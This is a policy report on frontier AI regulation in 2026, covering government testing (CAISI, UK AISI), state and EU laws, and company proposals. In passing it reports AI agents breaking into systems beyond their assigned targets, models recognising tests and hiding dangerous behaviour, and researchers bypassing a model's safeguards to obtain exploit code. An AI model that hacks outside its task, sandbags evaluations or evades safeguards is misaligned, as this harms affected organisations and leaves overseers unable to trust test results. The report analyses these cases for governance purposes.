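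The remaining advantage is accountability to the public. Voters can remove a government, but most of them have no say over who runs OpenAI. Lehane concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks and says that democratically accountable standards should replace that system. His argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if companies judged risk just as well as officials. How much accountability there is in practice depends on the law. Voters can't object to a standard they haven't seen, such as the hacking tests that the White House kept unpublished. Khan adds that policymakers need to be able to develop policy themselves, or they will only ratify what companies propose.

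### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from the law

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want binding federal rules, but in June 2026 they disagreed about whether a government should be able to stop a release. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint.

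Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI-driven AI research, and pacing the frontier. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Amodei, November | Altman and Brockman, November |
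|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI, with yearly outside audits | Public agencies or licensed third parties | Not specified |
| **Who can stop a model** | An agency or a court, in some options | Only the developer | Public agencies or licensed third parties | Not specified |
| **What the rule covers** | Mainly release | Public release | Training, internal deployment and release | Each step past an agreed capability limit |
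| **State laws** | Remain unless federal law is at least as strong | Give way on frontier safety | Can go further in most areas | No role for government described |

Anthropic's June framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It focuses on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. Developers would publish their test results, report on their overall risks every six months, and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days.

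Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. This makes sense because a penalty has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule. A fixed fine that deterred a small developer might cost a large one less than delaying a release by a month.

Amodei writes in his June essay that the release of a model that falls short should be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic is more tentative, presenting this power as one of several options and suggesting that policymakers could start with something lighter. An agency could act if:

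- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The government could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The framework's provision on time is directly relevant to brief testing. Outside testers had three working days with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, and the framework doesn't say how many days would be enough.

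Anthropic's framework is less like aviation regulation than the comparison suggests. A manufacturer can't put a new type of airliner into passenger service until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer would not need a certificate before each launch, and the agency would mostly react to published reports. One optional safeguard would also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both found the risk acceptable, the agency could not intervene because its own scientists disagreed. That would prevent some arbitrary decisions, but it would leave the final judgement with the developer and an evaluator that the developer may have chosen. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would reduce this problem.

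Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough expertise and staff. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block anything. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its response to them, then decide for itself.

A mandatory government test would do more to prevent developers from testing too little than to prevent them from judging the results too favourably. If every developer has to wait for the same test, none can get ahead by skipping it, even though CAISI has no power to stop a release. But a developer that interprets a worrying result in its own favour could still release the model. The publicity might drive away customers, which would be a real deterrent if the model was unreliable, but a weaker one if it endangered people other than its customers.

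The blueprint also lets developers release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, so the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would give CAISI more time without letting it delay a model indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act goes further than OpenAI on this point. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a higher threshold than Anthropic's "significant" risk, so officials might have to wait until a danger was close.

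Both companies say developers should remain liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic adds that obeying the federal rules should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits under state law. If it did, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than the rules required. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" but doesn't say what standard of care a court should apply. Khan regards this as the least developed part of the blueprint.

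Amodei's November principles go beyond the June framework by applying before release. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says that public agencies or licensed third parties could block a model's training as well as its deployment. The confirmed break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests, before a rule that applied only to release would have taken effect.

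The proposed speed limits also matter for the race itself, because in Gan's model a required safety budget reduced the risk much more when the labs also moved at a common speed. In June, Amodei had argued against getting ahead of the dangers visible at the time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he now also wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

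In their essay, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Building on Pachocki's proposal, they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argue that shared rules are necessary because a careful company would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

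Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, each firm in the two-firm example would still gain by breaking the agreement. The plan may be only part of what OpenAI wants, since Lehane wrote in September that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

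### Do regulators know enough, and can they act in time?

Amodei takes seriously two common objections to regulation. One, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects well enough to write good rules, and by the time the effects are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily.

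Amodei argues that when the dangers were still unclear, companies should have had to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could use that evidence to write narrow, binding rules. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois for this reason. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to have the power to block a model, provided that the power covers only the four named dangers and has protections against political favouritism.

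Transparency reduces the knowledge gap, but officials learn only what a company chooses to test and disclose. Khan observes that under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to withhold on grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything". One remedy is for the developer to give the regulator a confidential, unredacted copy. Anthropic would give such a copy to the independent evaluator.

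Limiting the power to named catastrophic risks makes the regulator's job easier, because it doesn't need a view on whether a chatbot is biased or gives poor tax advice. But the remaining questions include some of the hardest. According to Khan, nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is automating its own development. There are no agreed tests even for hacking and biological weapons, though testers can at least see whether a model breaks into a practice network. It therefore seems better to start by blocking releases over hacking than over loss of control, where the model may be hiding what it can do.

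Regulators' limited knowledge is an objection to a binding rule only where firms know more. Where neither can measure a model's danger, the developer is no better informed and still has a reason to release it. The objection is stronger when it concerns the burdens of a rule, because developers probably know much better than officials how long a test will take, what it will cost and which useful products it will delay.

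Acting too early is also dangerous. A law written in 2023 could have required a lot of paperwork about the wrong risks. Even Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations could become outdated, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. Khan notes that an agency changing binding rules would normally have to consult the public and give reasons. This would slow the agency down but make the rules more predictable and harder for companies to influence in private.

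So far, acting too late looks like the bigger problem in the United States. Amodei worried in June that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. That month, Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, released a 269-page draft AI bill with Lori Trahan. They later divided it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even passing a law may not be enough. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan says that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

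Starting with transparency was partly a political choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. Amodei says that measures such as transparency laws had seemed to be "all that was possible". Starting with transparency is a persuasive reply to the objection that rules come too early, since disclosure places little burden on developers and is useful whichever danger turns out to matter. But it does not adequately answer the objection that rules come too late. The evidence Amodei was waiting for arrived in April with Claude Mythos and again in July with the Hugging Face breach, but by early December Congress had not given any agency the power to block a model.

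Congress could deal with both objections by giving an agency a limited power in advance and specifying which test results would trigger it. The agency would then not have to wait for a new law each time a model crossed a threshold. Triggers are hard to choose for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, so the first version might cover only hacking.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, mandatory evaluations would begin only when CAISI was ready, but the blueprint gives no date. If Congress overrode the state laws at the start, they could be gone for years before the new rules worked. Khan considers this the most serious risk in the plan. Congress could avoid it by leaving the state laws in force until CAISI can run the evaluations.

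## How government testing and frontier AI laws work

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by May 2026 under voluntary agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major American frontier developers, a count that leaves out Meta.

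President Trump added a second route on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. A White House official said in Stanciuc's report that the agencies met the deadline. The White House hadn't published the framework a month later, so the order is the best public guide to how it works.

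### From submission to result

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. Publishing the tests could show attackers which techniques work and would let developers train their models to do well on them, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats rival companies alike.

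If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a law firm's commentary in Mondaq (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. However, the order sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed only three working days, as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would still be taking part. Testers may get longer in practice, since the 30 days end when the first partners receive the model and general release often comes later.

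Testers need the version of a model that customers will use, not just one with its safeguards removed, so they can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past. After a dispute with the government in June, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to provide both versions. It also offered computing power for the testers' research and staff to work alongside them. CAISI could hardly afford this help on its regular budget of $10 million a year, but accepting it would make CAISI dependent on a company it is supposed to test.

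The order covers only hacking, while CAISI's broader work includes testing whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This helps give testers the secret information that only governments have, although they would still need the security clearances that Khan mentions.

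Neither route is well suited to the accidents of 2026. Under the order, the government gets access shortly before a planned release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had no planned release, so the order would not have prompted OpenAI to give the government access to it.

The government and the developer see the results, but the public mostly doesn't. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing, but its reports were still not public in November, when Independent en Español published an Associated Press investigation, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Customers therefore rely mainly on the developer's system card, which can omit a government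 finding or present it favorably.

By October the administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center has a role in the new testing framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI publishes more of its results, including those from The Last Ones, a practice network that imitates a company's computer systems. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

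Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If a safety standard allowed a model to succeed up to half the time, these results would not show whether Mythos Preview met it.

UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version and three for GPT-5.5. The gap between the two Mythos versions is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that wide would appear about 37% of the time if both were equally capable and their nine successes had been split by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version took over in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change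 the institute's estimates, which is another reason to test the version the developer will release.

In a separate set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI pointed out that it had told the model to attack vulnerable networks and given it access to them. A well-defended company might resist much better. The results also don't show whether a model would attack a target that nobody had given it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

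OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its June models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. It also has far less money than UK AISI. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a $10 million loan, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times CAISI's regular $10 million. These estimates imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

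### Have government tests changed a release?

The United States government restricted two frontier releases in June 2026. These cases show that the government can delay a model's release without a licensing law, but not that a test result was the reason for either restriction.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

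*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers.

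Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to them and to Amazon's report could check its findings.

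How far a bypass goes matters too. Fable 5's automatic filters deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past them may reach only harmless answers. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score a bypass, based on:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
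- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A regulator could set a pass mark on such a scale. The version Anthropic described in June did not include a score at which a developer must withdraw its model.

During the ban, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's evaluation gave no reason for the ban, though it may have helped end the ban.

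The other restricted model was GPT-5.6. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and, at the government's request, limited it from 26 June to a small group of partners whose details it shared with the officials. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The limited release lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July after more testing and meetings with officials. Business Today's *OpenAI to unveil GPT 5.6 on July 9* (2026) mentions the testing and meetings but gives no results. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model that the government cleared for release through an access process.

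These restrictions seem to contradict the June order, which bars the government from using the frontier-model provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement. But the order also leaves every department with its existing legal powers, including export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick even described the work on Fable 5 as an effort to "analyze and approve" it, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The law firm in Mondaq had predicted that a voluntary process could become nearly mandatory because companies that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny.

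In June, officials were concerned about a risk and could impose a severe consequence, but they had not published a test or pass mark that developers could prepare for. Restricting one company at a time also does little to slow a race. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's customers could turn to GPT-5.5, so the ban cost Anthropic business without giving OpenAI a reason to test for longer.

Government testing had its clearest effect on GPT-5.5. UK AISI got round the model's safeguards, and OpenAI changed them before launch. There is no publicly known case of a test result by itself leading a government to stop a model.

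### What the laws require

Most frontier AI laws require developers to assess their models' risks themselves and tell the public or a regulator how they address them, rather than submit the models for government testing. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that companies should have to publish and follow safety frameworks. California was the first US state to adopt such a law, SB 53.

The table compares it with New York's RAISE Act and with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

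| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties generally start above 10^25 operations |
| **What they must do** | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test the most capable models, and assess and reduce their risks |
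| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Outside audits** | Not required | Not required | The EU AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
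| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 has the same three main elements as the other state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists them as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California set the thresholds to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models without burdening anyone else (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). As a result, a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from most of the duties until its revenue passes the threshold.

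California's $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum at which the state's main duties apply. A European fine of 3% of turnover is about 11 days of revenue for any large company. A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million to OpenAI or Anthropic, so California's fine probably matters more for the publicity than for the money, unless a court counts many separate violations.

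The definition of an incident can matter as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under California's SB 53 as enacted, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company during a test, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer in that way, could fall outside both parts of the definition. Google may therefore have acted lawfully in California when it said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for four months, even though a regulator would have wanted to know about them.

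### A company's own framework or an outside pass mark

A company can comply with a law that requires it to follow its own framework even if that framework is weak. For example, a hypothetical developer, Harrow, has a framework that covers the risk of its model helping untrained people break into office networks. Under the framework, ten Harrow employees each try for an hour, and Harrow treats the model as dangerous only if at least six get in. Harrow publishes the framework and runs the test as described, and one employee gets in. It then publishes the result and releases the model.

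Harrow has kept its promises, disclosed its method and told no lies, so a law like California's gives the state little to punish. Suppose the law had instead imposed the standard from the earlier example, in which an outside laboratory gives 40 untrained people eight hours each and the model passes if at most two get in. If seven get in, Harrow cannot legally release the model, even though the model and the company's honesty are the same as before.

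Laws that hold a company to its own framework can also discourage strict promises. Suppose a rival of Harrow's uses the same 40-person test but promises to hold back its model if more than one person gets in. Two people get in, and the rival releases the model anyway. It has broken its framework and can be fined, although its model would pass the outside standard and is much safer than Harrow's. The state has good reason to punish a broken promise, but other companies' lawyers will see that Harrow took less legal risk and will advise their clients to promise less.

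SB 53 also lets a company change its promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it gave California no power to make the company keep that pledge.

The Californian approach still has advantages. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The 40-person test, for example, would miss the danger if criminals stopped working with a chatbot and let an autonomous agent do the whole attack. Publication also lets security researchers examine a framework like Harrow's, and they would quickly point out that an hour is too short.

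*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a rule somewhere between the two. A federal law would forbid developers to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and agencies could turn good industry practice into binding minimum standards. "Unreasonable" is less precise than a pass mark, so a developer might learn what it means only in court. But the standard would come from outside the company, so Harrow could no longer defend itself merely by showing that it had followed its own plan.

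California considered stronger measures and dropped them. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). SB 53 left that requirement out. Its final version also removed the attorney general's power to make rules under the law, and instead asks the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes to it. California would therefore need a new statute to add a pass mark. That may be tolerable in a legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year, as ARI notes, but Congress is much slower.

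The EU AI Act differs mainly in letting a regulator overrule the company's judgment of risk. A provider that follows the EU's code of practice still decides what level of risk it considers acceptable, so Harrow could begin with the same weak test. But the EU AI Office could run its own evaluation of the model and conclude that Harrow had misjudged the danger. The Commission could then require better safeguards or restrict the model's sale. This gives Harrow a reason to be stricter from the start, if it thinks the office has the staff and skill to find the problem. However, Harrow wouldn't know in advance what result would be good enough, as it would with a pass mark set by an outside body.

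### Early compliance and enforcement

In November 2026, about ten months after SB 53 took effect, the Carnegie Endowment published a review of the law by Ziosi and 12 co-authors. They describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy.

The review suggests that California's system for checking what companies disclose is not yet well developed. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that companies had followed the law, though this isn't evidence that they have broken it. The review recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluations and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It leaves open which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. A rule requiring more detailed frameworks would force Harrow to describe its one-hour test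 more fully, but not to replace it.

After working on the review, one co-author joined Anthropic and another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. A member of the review's advisory group has since joined OpenAI. Their moves to both AI companies and government show how few people have this expertise.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, but for public nuisance, a much older legal concept that doesn't depend on whether a company followed its safety framework.

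The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, for example about how thoroughly it tested a model, but it can't require a safety test before release.

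The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year, about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Transformer reports that supporters wanted more, but that a procedural rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. The larger draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million. It would also require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Neither measure would let CAISI stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would go further, with its proposed power to suspend development.

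Australia may require independent testing before the United States does. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that proposed legislation would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluations of their models and quickly report incidents to the government. Parliament had not passed the legislation by mid-November. The proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

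According to Mills, neither Australia nor the EU has specified which testing methods would satisfy its rules. That leaves room to update the tests, but it also leaves companies and evaluators to argue about which tests are adequate. Some frontier models can also recognise a test and hide dangerous behaviour during it, so a model may behave differently once customers are using it, even if the law requires an independent evaluator and gives the evaluator plenty of time.

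## How governments bring companies and other affected groups to agreement

The groups below are also affected by a release standard, so they share developers' and evaluators' interest in which tests are adequate. Each group wants something different from the standard. These descriptions are generalisations, since members of a group often disagree.

| Group | What it mostly wants from a release standard |
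|---|---|
| Leading developers | Predictable rules that also bind their rivals |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Requirements they can afford, and rules that don't assume a developer can switch a model off |
| Business customers | Reliable models, available to them as soon as to their competitors |
| Operators of critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids | Time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the model |
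| Safety researchers | Enough time and access to test, and freedom to publish |
| Workers | Protection for staff who report dangers, and a say in how AI changes their jobs |
| Civil society groups | Tests for harms such as discrimination as well as for catastrophes |
| Other governments | Access for their own testers, and fair treatment of their own companies |

### A dispute over the length of testing

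Suppose a government has to choose between 20 and 60 working days of outside testing for models that are very good at finding software flaws. Researchers prefer 60 because it gives them time to design new tests. A leading developer prefers 20 but could accept 60 if its rivals had to wait too. A smaller developer worries more about the cost. If supporting the testers costs $2 million, a company that earns $500 million a year would spend 0.4% of its revenue, while one that earns $10 million would spend 20%.

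A hospital network might dislike both options because it wants the model early, to look for security flaws in its own systems, but wants potential attackers to get it late. The government could therefore let vetted defenders use the model after 20 days and everyone else after 60. A good mediator looks for trades like this, in which each group gives up something that matters less to it than to someone else. The smaller developer would still need help with its costs, perhaps from public funds.

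Other governments can unintentionally lengthen the wait. If the United States, Britain and the EU each required a separate 20-day test, one after another, testing would take 60 days. If they tested at the same time or accepted each other's results, it could take only 20.

### What a government adds to a negotiation

A mediator has to decide whom to invite, who writes the draft, what evidence participants must share, how the drafters answer objections, and who decides if agreement fails. A private body can do much of this. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on "human-centred" AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories in December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the talks followed an invitation from King Charles and took two months.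 But a nonprofit lacks a government's legal power to demand evidence or bind a company that stays away.

A government can also use its legal power to change what a company would lose by refusing to agree. Suppose a developer would spend 8 to comply with a law on its own, but could also comply by signing an agreed code. It would then accept any code that cost it less than 8. Without the law, it would lose nothing by refusing, so it would sign only a code that it expected to benefit from.

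### Drafting the EU code of practice

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on the code in September 2024, according to the European Commission. They included developers, businesses that build on other companies' models, academics and civil society groups.

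The EU AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than any of these groups, to lead four working groups and draft the text. Three of the working groups dealt with systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, their subjects were how to identify and assess those risks, how to reduce them technically, and how companies should govern them.

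The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and received 354 written submissions on it. They produced two more drafts by March 2025 and the final code in July. Because the Commission published each draft, participants could see whether their objections had changed anything.

The second draft of the safety rules separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which they could choose whether to address. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, found that Google and Microsoft had sent confidential papers to EU member states arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on the optional list. The third draft moved discrimination there. Developers then had to check for it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's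 most advanced capabilities.

The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, though the experts may have had their own reasons. A standard that concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control gives testers more time for each, but it gives less protection to people whom a biased model might, for example, turn down for a job. Members of the European Parliament objected that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

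### Who had access to the drafters

Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said the AI Office never sent them the minutes it had promised. At the general meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

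When the European Commission announced the third draft of the EU AI Code of Practice, it offered dedicated workshops to developers and member states. This is hard to reconcile with a Commission spokesman's statement that there was no "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

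There was a reasonable case for talking to developers separately, since they know best which tests are feasible. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But sending everyone the minutes would have taken almost no effort and would have let other groups answer the developers' arguments.

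Even with equal access, civil society groups would have had less influence than large companies. Many had only one or two people to follow the whole process, while large companies had policy teams. Developers also had more leverage because they could refuse to sign. The drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out, but one civil society representative said the code would have been "a joke" if the leading developers had refused to sign. The AI Act reduced that leverage, because a developer that refused would still have to comply with the law.

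A government that wants weaker groups to have more influence has to do more than invite them to take part. It could pay for their technical advisers, or make the drafters explain in public why they rejected an objection. It could also give some of the groups a vote on the final text, though it would then have to decide which groups represent the public.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

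According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups mostly called the final code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had given in to technology companies too often. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the code strikes a fair balance, because each side has a reason to complain however strict the code is.

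A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign. OpenAI and Google later signed, as did Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Meta is not among the 21 full signatories on the European Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

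The Commission and a board of member states had the final say and accepted the code as adequate. But the Commission says it can only judge the code as a whole. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code excuses developers from some of the energy reporting the Act requires. If the Commission is right about its powers, it can't correct one faulty measure without rejecting the whole code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* announced an inquiry into this, which was still open in May 2026.

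The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers took effect. Some covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Companies risk a fine if they give misleading answers, so the AI Office gets better evidence from these requests than it could from a drafting workshop.

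The AI Office and the signatories also meet in a taskforce to work out what the code requires in practice. In July 2026 it discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let a developer accept a danger because other models already pose it. The office said developers could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and if they met strict standards of evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report. This could help stop developers from using one company's exception to justify their own.

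Civil society groups are again at a disadvantage, because the taskforce includes only the signatories and the AI Office. Its choices can matter a great deal, since in October 2026 the European Commission was still working out, in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. Outsiders can send complaints to the AI Office, and employees can use a whistleblower tool, but both mostly help enforce rules after others have decided what they mean.

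### Choosing who gets a dangerous model first

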